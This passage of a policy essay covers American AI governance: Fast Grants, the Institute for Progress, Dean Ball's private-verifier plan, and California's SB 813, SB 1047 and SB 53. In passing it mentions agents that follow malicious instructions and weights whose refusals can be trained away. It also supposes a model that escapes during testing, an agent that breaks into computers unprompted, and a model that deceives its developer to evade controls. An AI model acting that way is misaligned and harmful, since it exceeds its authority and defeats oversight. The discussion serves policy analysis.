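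Cowen would agree with Klein and Thompson that there are too many procedural vetoes, meaning points at which a lawsuit, review or hearing can stop a project. A project that needs ten separate approvals, with a 90 per cent chance of getting each, has only a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten. If it needed five, the chance would be 59 per cent.

Cowen disagrees with Klein and Thompson about what the state should do once it can act. He mainly wants it to support markets and provide things that markets neglect, while Klein and Thompson want it to choose goals and pursue them. For example, it could promise to buy a new medicine or low-carbon cement before anyone has invented it, to give companies a reason to develop it. Both sides want faster approval of power lines, but Klein and Thompson are more willing to have government plan and finance them.

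Many of these vetoes exist for good reasons. Americans created them partly because planners in the 1950s and 1960s had built motorways through city neighbourhoods over residents' objections. Klein and Thompson accept this but argue that the remedy went too far. California's legislators partly agreed, and in June 2025 they exempted most new housing in built-up areas from the state's environmental review law.

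The argument for removing vetoes is harder to apply to AI, because a safety test that can stop a release is also a veto. A reformer who wants to keep the test while removing other vetoes needs a reason other than state capacity, though state capacity does help explain why the test might be worth having only if the testers are competent.

### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison and Cowen tried out a faster institution when the pandemic began. According to Fortune (2023), they started Fast Grants after a five-minute call in March 2020. Laboratories were closing, and scientists were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to work on COVID-19. Collison and Cowen feared that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, would move too slowly.

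They launched the programme about ten days later through the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, scientists at academic institutions who were already working on COVID-19 could request $10,000 to $500,000 if their work could help within six months. Reviewers decided within 48 hours, and winners could spend the money as they liked as long as they posted their results publicly without waiting for a journal. At the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful proposal in three stages.

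The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 serious ones within a week (RealKM, 2021). Over 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021) lists Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Arnold Ventures and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative among the donors.

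Cowen, Collison and the biologist Patrick Hsu later surveyed the recipients. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 32 per cent said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. The founders' best example is SalivaDirect, a spit test for the virus. Its inventors at Yale could not get money in time from their School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion.

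These figures are weak evidence that the grants caused so much extra research. The recipients had reason to be grateful, and those who answered may have been the most satisfied. The founders' poll on how scientists spend their time drew 81 responses, less than a third of the number of grants. More importantly, recipients can't know what would have happened if they had been rejected. Many rejected scientists find money elsewhere, so the survey needed a comparison with applicants who just missed out.

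The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared researchers who narrowly won ordinary grants from the National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed them. A typical grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Most of the researchers who narrowly missed a grant had evidently continued their research anyway. Fast Grants may have made more difference, because a delay of a few months mattered so much in 2020. The founders could have tested this by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers rated about equally, since they had 4,000 applications for fewer than 300 grants.

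The programme was a more convincing test of speed, since it showed that a small staff can choose plausible projects in two days. But it relied on slower institutions. Universities and federal agencies had spent many years paying for the applicants' laboratories, training and reputations, which let reviewers judge them quickly. Private donors can also accept a bad grant more easily than an official who must defend it to Congress. Government can sometimes move quickly too. The National Science Foundation already had a scheme called RAPID, which lets staff approve urgent proposals without outside review, and used it for COVID-19.

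The scientists' complaints about normal funding may be the more useful result. Over 55 per cent of poll respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their working time on grant applications, which they could report without guessing what might have happened under other circumstances.

### The Institute for Progress

Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp wanted to change the federal agencies themselves. They worked on technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, before founding the Institute for Progress (IFP), which covers science funding, skilled immigration, infrastructure, biosecurity and AI. Most of IFP's proposals would speed up technology, though an e/acc supporter might suspect it of wanting to slow technology down because Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, has been an important donor.

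IFP influences government partly by working within government procedures, as in its partnership with the National Science Foundation. It also recruits people who know how agencies work. Saif Khan, for example, worked on technology policy at the White House and the Commerce Department under President Biden before becoming a fellow at IFP. Its newsletter, *Statecraft*, publishes interviews with officials about how they got particular things done.

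The partnership may have contributed to one of its clearest successes. Watney had proposed giving large, long-term grants to "X-Labs", independent organisations that would pursue a research problem as a team, instead of many small grants to individual professors. In December 2025 the foundation announced Tech Labs, a similar programme that offers teams $10 million to $50 million a year.

IFP's AI work draws on several of the ideas already described. In *Preparing for Launch*, the essay introducing its August 2025 collection *The Launch Sequence*, IFP says it applies "progress studies, defensive accelerationism, and differential technology development". The collection identifies two problems that companies won't solve unaided: the benefits of AI may arrive too slowly, and companies have too little reason to deal with some of its risks. Fist, Burga and Hwang, who wrote the essay, therefore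 want the United States to speed up both beneficial and defensive technologies. IFP later invited proposals for a second round, offering authors $10,000 for each one it publishes.

### Three proposals from The Launch Sequence

*The Launch Sequence* partly answers Jason Crawford's complaint that supporters of differential development rarely work out which inventions would help. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) lists the collection's essays for effective altruists, including one by Simon Grimm on generating the data AI would need to detect new outbreaks reliably.

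Grimm's method is metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as sewage, and uses a computer to sort the fragments. It can find a virus that nobody was looking for, while an ordinary laboratory test checks for a known one. The main difficulty is that sewage contains very little of any one virus. If one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 100 from that virus. If the share is one in a billion, the laboratory will find one on average and has a 37 per cent chance of finding none.

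AI could help by learning which genetic sequences sewage normally contains and flagging an unfamiliar one whose amount doubles every week. This requires a great deal of data from many places, and no company earns much by collecting it, so the project is a good candidate for public funding. It also depends on the state's capacity to respond, because a warning would save lives only if officials acted on it.

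"The Great Refactor" applies the same reasoning to software, proposing that AI translate old C and C++ code into Rust, a newer programming language, on a large scale. Much of the open-source code that everyone relies on is in C and C++, which let a program write outside the part of memory meant for it. An attacker can use such a mistake to take over a computer. Microsoft has said that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixes each year are memory errors of this general kind. Rust checks for most of these errors before a program can run.

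Using AI to translate old code into Rust takes much less work than the mathematical proof that engineers wrote for the seL4 kernel, but it guarantees less. Rust can't detect faulty logic in a password check, and an AI translator could add new mistakes, so engineers would have to run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. The work still seems worthwhile because volunteers maintain much of this code and don't have the time or money to rewrite it.

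The third example, "Mapping the Brain for Alignment", is far more speculative. It would chart every connection between the neurons of a mammal's brain. According to *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security*, the map would help with basic problems in neuroscience, psychology and AI robustness. Animals cope with unfamiliar situations better than many AI systems do, and some have social instincts, so a map might show how brains produce these abilities. In 2024 scientists completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many, and a map wouldn't by itself explain what the connections do, so the results may come too late to affect the AI systems that worry people now.

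IFP can claim more influence over the general direction of policy than over these projects. American health officials already sequence viruses from travellers and aircraft wastewater, but that programme began in 2021, before IFP's proposal. No federal agency appears to have adopted the code translation or brain-mapping proposals as IFP published them.

### Data centres, testing and visas

AI data centres need a lot of electricity, and new power stations and power lines can take years to approve. If a project needs a federal permit or uses federal land, the National Environmental Policy Act usually requires officials to study the project's environmental effects first, and opponents can sue if they think the study is inadequate. Arnab Datta and Tim Fist of IFP proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up approvals for very large data centres and their power supply.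 In return, developers would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments.

Biden and Trump each adopted parts of IFP's proposal. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on security and clean power. Trump replaced the order that July. He kept the use of federal land, told agencies to shorten environmental reviews, and dropped Biden's conditions. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. IFP has therefore got much of the speed it wanted, but less of the security meant to accompany it.

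IFP also wants government to be good at testing AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models with developers' voluntary cooperation and cannot block a release. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. Officials can't get this kind of information from company press releases, so even someone who opposes licensing could want CAISI to have more staff and computers.

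The Trump administration kept the centre but removed "safety" from its name, and in July 2025 assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Its legal basis was still weak a year later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June 2026 congressional draft that would establish the centre by statute.

IFP wants the United States to admit more scientists and engineers and to choose them better. Most employers compete for 85,000 new H-1B visas a year, which the government long awarded by lottery. IFP's Jeremy Neufeld argued for giving them to the highest-paid applicants. The administration changed the lottery for 2026, but it gave extra entries to people whose pay is high for their occupation and region. An experienced worker in a low-paid occupation can therefore get four entries while a young AI engineer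 with a higher salary gets one. In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, which makes it harder for startups and universities to hire from abroad. On balance, policy has moved further from what IFP wanted on immigration than in any other area.

### Dean Ball's case for private governance

Dean Ball wants government to oversee AI without writing most of the rules itself. He was a research fellow at Mercatus and opposed California's SB 1047 in his newsletter. In spring 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan. He left that August and returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank where Samuel Hammond also works.

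In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thanks people from across the AI dispute, including Cowen, Adam Thierer, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. His own position also draws on several sides. He thinks AI may soon match people at a wide range of intellectual work, that its makers do not fully understand it, and that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse. But he doubts that a single agency could keep up with the technology or resist political pressure.

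He also objects to rules that apply to any model above some threshold, because developers change their models almost weekly and such rules would eventually cover small firms. He would instead regulate the few companies at the frontier, including how they use models internally.

Ball also argues against relying on lawsuits. He thinks AI will be a basic technology like the telephone, and a victim of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. He argues that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything drinkers later did with their intelligence. He adds that victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money, and that they receive only about half of what American courts award.

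The analogy with telephones is imperfect. A telephone company can't teach a caller to build a weapon, and it can't train its network to refuse. An AI developer can do something about misuse, which is a reason to hold it responsible for reasonable precautions. Ball's proposal accepts this up to a point:

1. Lawmakers create a commission that licenses private verifiers, which must have technical expertise and be independent of industry.
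2. Each verifier publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose to join. The verifier then audits it once a year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. A certified developer is protected from tort claims, which are private lawsuits for harm, when someone else misuses its model.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the verifier withdraws the certificate.
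6. The commission audits the verifiers and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its work.

Under this protection, a company would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people. Ball would also consider capping the protection, for example at $500 million of property damage.

Ball wants several verifiers so that they can try different methods and keep costs down. One might specialise in open models and another in startups that build agents. The idea builds on the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, and it follows the preference for competition that Hayek's admirers have in other fields. Ball also expects verifiers to use AI in their work, which would let small organisations examine much more than they can now.

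### What California signed

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned a version of the idea into draft legislation. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California as SB 813. The first version went further than Ball's paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have let a certified developer defeat almost any claim for injury or property damage unless it had caused the harm intentionally. The protection also covered companies that only used the product. In the committee's example, a taxi firm notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but keeps its cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have won damages from either the taxi firm or the system's developer.

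Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because it protected companies too much, while business groups objected to its vague standards. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned against deciding too early what rules AI should follow and who should certify compliance. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the shield. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would then have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could have challenged this with evidence. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), by January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards. Legislators later dropped the commission too.

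Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) differs from Ball's plan on almost every important point.

| | Ball's proposal | SB 813 as introduced | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | A new commission | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| What verifiers do | Certify developers | Certify models and applications | Assess risks; the law creates no certificate |
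| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |
| Effect on lawsuits | Protection when others misuse a model | A defence against nearly all injury and property claims | An audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The signed law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving verifiers. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Verifiers must remain independent of the companies they assess. The companies may pay verifiers at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

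*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the bill the first such law in the nation. But that spring, Connecticut had already enacted a pilot much closer to Ball's idea. The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

California's law gives developers little reason to take part beyond a possible gain in reputation. Their legal position hardly changes, because California judges could already consider whether a company had followed a respectable standard. The Consumer Attorneys of California made this point when they opposed the original shield. The law's main effect is to create a recognised profession of AI auditors that later laws could require companies to use.

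Some lawmakers already want to require independent checks. An Illinois bill passed in May 2026 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to get an independent audit every year, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire federally licensed verifiers. The act would use private verifiers, as Ball proposed, but would make participation mandatory rather than voluntary. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the act on the ground that it would create a market for independent checking.

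### Whether verifiers would compete to be lenient

The Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the original SB 813 because verifiers that compete for customers have a reason to lower their standards. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings later collapsed.

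Experimental evidence also comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and having other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

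Ball's answer is to penalise developers that choose a lax verifier. When the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every company that verifier certified loses protection from lawsuits, including companies that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* goes further and predicts that competition will produce a "race to the top", in which verifiers try to offer better tests than their rivals. That could happen if customers, insurers and governments can tell a good test from a bad one. Fathom acknowledges that demand for independent checks is still too weak for the market to operate on a large scale.

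A simple calculation shows how strong Ball's deterrent would have to be. Suppose a verifier has $n$ clients who each bring in the same profit, and one will leave unless it gets an easy audit. Being strict costs the verifier one client. Being lenient carries a probability $q$ of losing the licence and all $n$ clients. Leniency then pays, on average, if

$$q < \frac{1}{n}$$

A verifier with five clients will be strict only if it thinks leniency gives it at least a 20 per cent chance of losing its licence. The commission might discover frequent faults that often, but it is much less likely to discover that a verifier has overlooked a rare danger until that danger causes a catastrophe.

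A larger verifier has more to lose, but the commission may not dare to punish it. If one firm certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its role in the Enron scandal. Only four large auditors remained, and prosecutors had good reason to avoid destroying another.

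California's ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings helps only a little, because a company that dislikes a strict report can still hire a different auditor next year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger, so it has a stronger reason than an auditor to look for one. But the worst disasters would bankrupt insurers as well as developers, so insurance has the same limit as liability.

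The Gujarat experiment suggests a more direct remedy: let companies pay for audits but not choose the auditor. Anthropic has proposed part of this in a policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes. Under its proposal, government or a common fund would pay evaluators, so that none depends on a single developer. Assigning verifiers at random would go further, but it would remove the competition for clients that Ball relies on to keep costs down and improve the tests.

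## The fight over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. According to Kris Yotam Wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which was much stricter than the mild law on AI auditors he signed two years later. With SB 1047, techno-optimists who had argued about regulation in general had to take positions on a particular text, and both sides made factual claims that anyone can check against it.

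### What the final bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to update the operation thresholds by 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

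Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime;
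- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its own control, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. It had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

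Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that is at most $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to order a company to stop.

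### How the bill changed

The February version covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Since training becomes more efficient every year, small companies would eventually have built such models. Wiener later added the $100 million cost threshold to exempt them.

Until August, the bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a new regulator funded by fees and fines on developers. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, reported in *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators abolished the division, removed every mention of perjury, stopped requiring checks on computing customers, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

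A committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. The amendments removed the references to perjury and made penalties for developers depend largely on harm or an imminent threat, but the customer checks stayed. The amendments also replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. He thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but was not certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, collected the final reactions in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* and estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75 per cent of what it wanted.

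### Who objected to this bill, and who to any such bill

Andreessen's firm, a16z, would have opposed any law of this type, however well drafted. Midha (2024), then a general partner at the firm, made its case in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He said there should be "zero liability at the model layer", and that government should pursue people who misuse AI instead of regulating the models. He considered the idea of models going rogue largely science fiction. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng similarly argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology itself.

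Midha also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford lawyers and small ones could not. But OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic gave it only qualified support, though both stood to gain if he was right. a16z was not simply speaking for small companies either, since Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that both a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI.

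OpenAI objected mainly that regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company was also supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI therefore did not object to all state laws on AI, although it could consistently think that weapons and cyberattacks were more of a federal matter than fake images.

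Dean Ball's objections were more conditional. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that if AI became dangerous enough, something like the amended bill would be among the gentlest ways to deal with it. He did not think that time had come, and he put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters. He also expected the new board to be inexpert and politicised, and complained that the bill relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source AI, endorsed the goal of responsible development but said in their letter to Wiener that the bill needed improvement so that it would not harm open-source developers.

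Effective accelerationists were more hostile. From the New World, a newsletter with an accelerationist outlook, dismissed the bill's concerns as baseless and said that the August amendments had reduced it from nuking Silicon Valley three times to nuking it twice. Elon Musk then endorsed the bill, although it would probably cover his own AI company. Martin Casado of a16z joked that Musk had moved out of California and was now supporting a law to hurt it. Mowshowitz reports that Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, made the same claim, which was about Musk's motives rather than the bill. Verdon's broader position, that open-source AI should go unregulated, would rule out almost any law that applied to open models.

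Vitalik Buterin was closer to the supporters, though they exaggerated how close. The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* (2024) opened by claiming that he backed the bill, and *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist*, a supporters' appeal, listed him among those who praised it. His comments, as reported in Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate*, were more a question than an endorsement. He asked what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights, and added that, on a charitable reading, it was meant to require safety tests and stop the release of models with dangerous capabilities. His later plan for liability started with users, whereas SB 1047 put nearly all the responsibility on developers.

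Jason Crawford's general principles give reasons both for and against SB 1047. The bill required the testing he favours, and no official had to approve a model. But its customer checks resemble the control over computing clusters that he rejects, and a board with power over the thresholds could have grown, as Ball expected, into the kind of agency Crawford fears.

### Startups, prison and open models

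Midha said the bill would soon cover startups, because cheaper computing and better methods would make the most advanced models of the time easy to build. That was a fair criticism of the February version, but Wiener had added the cost threshold before Midha made it. With that change, the danger was instead that the bill would miss powerful models. Suppose a training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs $150 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $75 million and the bill no longer covers it. If better methods let a company match that model with fewer operations, its model falls below the computing threshold.

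The bill's thresholds applied to models, whatever the size of the company, so Wiener was not quite right either when he said it covered only large labs and not startups. A few young AI companies have raised enough money to spend $100 million on a training run. But nearly all startups build on models that other companies have trained, and the bill would have affected them only if those companies had changed what they offered.

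Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse was mostly false. Earlier versions of the bill did require developers to certify compliance annually under penalty of perjury, as Reason noted. But Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. The final bill dropped perjury and required only a signed statement, and its own penalties were civil.

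The dispute over open models is harder to settle. Some opponents argued that the shutdown rule would ban them because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. That argument fails because the final text applied only to copies the developer controlled. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander listed the supposed ban among the "dumb objections". No model released by July 2024 had used $10^{26}$ operations in training, according to Wiener, so the bill would not have applied to any open model then available.

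However, SB 1047 could have stopped companies from releasing the weights of the most dangerous future models, even though it did not ban open models. Developers would have had to test for what people might do to a model after its release, including removing its safeguards. They would also have had to take reasonable care over copies that others had modified slightly. Suppose a company's model could help someone make a deadly virus but was trained to refuse. Anyone with the weights could train the refusals away for a small sum. The company could still sell access through its own servers, but it probably could not release the weights until someone invented safeguards that users can't remove. Ball said this put open models in "purgatory", while supporters considered preventing such releases the purpose of the bill.

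Ball also worried that the bill ignored trade-offs, because a safeguard against misuse may make a model less useful. But reasonable care is an old legal standard that takes costs into account. In a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm that it would remove, and $L$ is the size of the loss. If a $5 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $500 million disaster by 2 percentage points, it prevents $10 million of expected damage, and a careful developer would install it. If it costs $20 million, a careful developer could leave it out. Courts do not apply this mechanically, and nobody knows $P$ for a new AI model, so Ball was right that developers would find it hard to predict a judgment.

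He exaggerated when he compared the bill to making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with a computer. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law, even if its model had contributed to a disaster.

### Where supporters overstated their case

In July, Wiener wrote to a16z and Y Combinator that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But the bill at that time allowed the attorney general to seek penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, which is why Anthropic asked him to narrow the penalties. The final version allowed penalties for harm that was not catastrophic, or for an imminent threat to public safety.

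He was right that the bill required no licence. He was also right that it would not have driven companies out of California, because it applied to any developer doing business there, and a company could have avoided it only by giving up its Californian customers.

He also called the bill a "light touch" because leading developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models. That was accurate for testing, but the developers had not agreed to annual outside audits or to lawsuits by a state attorney general. Alexander wrote that the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid", which is nearly true but omits the clause on other harms of comparable severity. A court would have had to decide what that clause covered.

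### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his veto message, in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether an AI system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he thought smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

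Newsom could be right about small models. A small system trained on data about viruses might be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger chatbot. But his objection is an argument for a broader law, which would have covered many more startups, while a16z and its allies were asking for a narrower law or none.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that the bill was not comprehensive enough. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz said he would be shocked to learn that Newsom really believed this, and argued that the governor was thinking of his presidential ambitions. Outsiders can't know Newsom's motives, but lobbying was intense. *California’s AI Act Vetoed*, an opinion article, quotes Newsom's remark that the bill had "created its own weather system".

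Newsom also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He appointed a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to propose something better.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The experts recommended more transparency, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their report. The bill passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the signed text of SB 53, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

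| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million in computing | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
| Who has most of the duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
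| Safety plan | Must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company chooses its own measures, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

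Like SB 1047, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and includes plans for a public computing cluster. It has no shutdown rule, no checks on computing customers and no new regulator. Developers who release open weights are not responsible for what other people do with them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener summed up one difference as "No liability" when he announced the amendments to SB 53.

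Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold, leaves out small, specialised models, and adds a test of company size that narrows it further. But SB 53 requires less of developers and exposes them to smaller penalties. Newsom could reply that a law requiring companies to publish information is less likely to give false security than one presented as preventing catastrophes. Still, the difference in burden explains his two decisions better than the reason he gave in 2024.

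Midha's old complaint about the threshold is also more accurate without the $100 million condition. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford $10^{26}$ operations, and SB 53 will cover them. They will have little to fear, because they mostly need to publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, and the law's fines apply only to large developers.

Several former critics accepted the new approach. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright before it passed. Ball praised its drafters for respecting technical reality and showing restraint, which supports his claim that he had objected to SB 1047 in particular, not to every frontier AI law. a16z remained opposed. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, welcomed some of the provisions for startups but objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI. SB 53 did not impose liability for misuse,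 include perjury provisions or threaten open models, so the firm's remaining disagreement was over whether a state should regulate development at all. New York later adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but there is little evidence yet of what it has achieved. Companies send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries of these reports, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers' complaints.

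An early dispute concerned the rule that a company must follow its own safety plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's published framework required. OpenAI denied this. Only the attorney general can take such a case to court, so the group could only complain publicly.

The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that commits to strict, specific safeguards is much more likely to be fined for breaking its promise than one that makes vague commitments. The law limits this by requiring a company to publish and justify any important change to its plan within 30 days, which may embarrass a company that weakens its safeguards. Fines alone will not deter the largest companies, since a business with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half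 an hour.

SB 53 also leaves out some incidents that would worry people in AI safety. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to and does $100 million of damage, but hurts nobody. The damage is well below the $1 billion threshold, so the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer to evade controls. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it counted unrequested behaviour by a model as an incident if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

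## Federal preemption of state AI laws and the 2026 elections

Andreessen's firm, a16z, opposed California's SB 53 because it did not want a state to regulate how companies develop AI. In 2025 and 2026 the firm asked Congress to take that power away from the states, and its founders helped pay for an election campaign with the same aim.

### How preemption works

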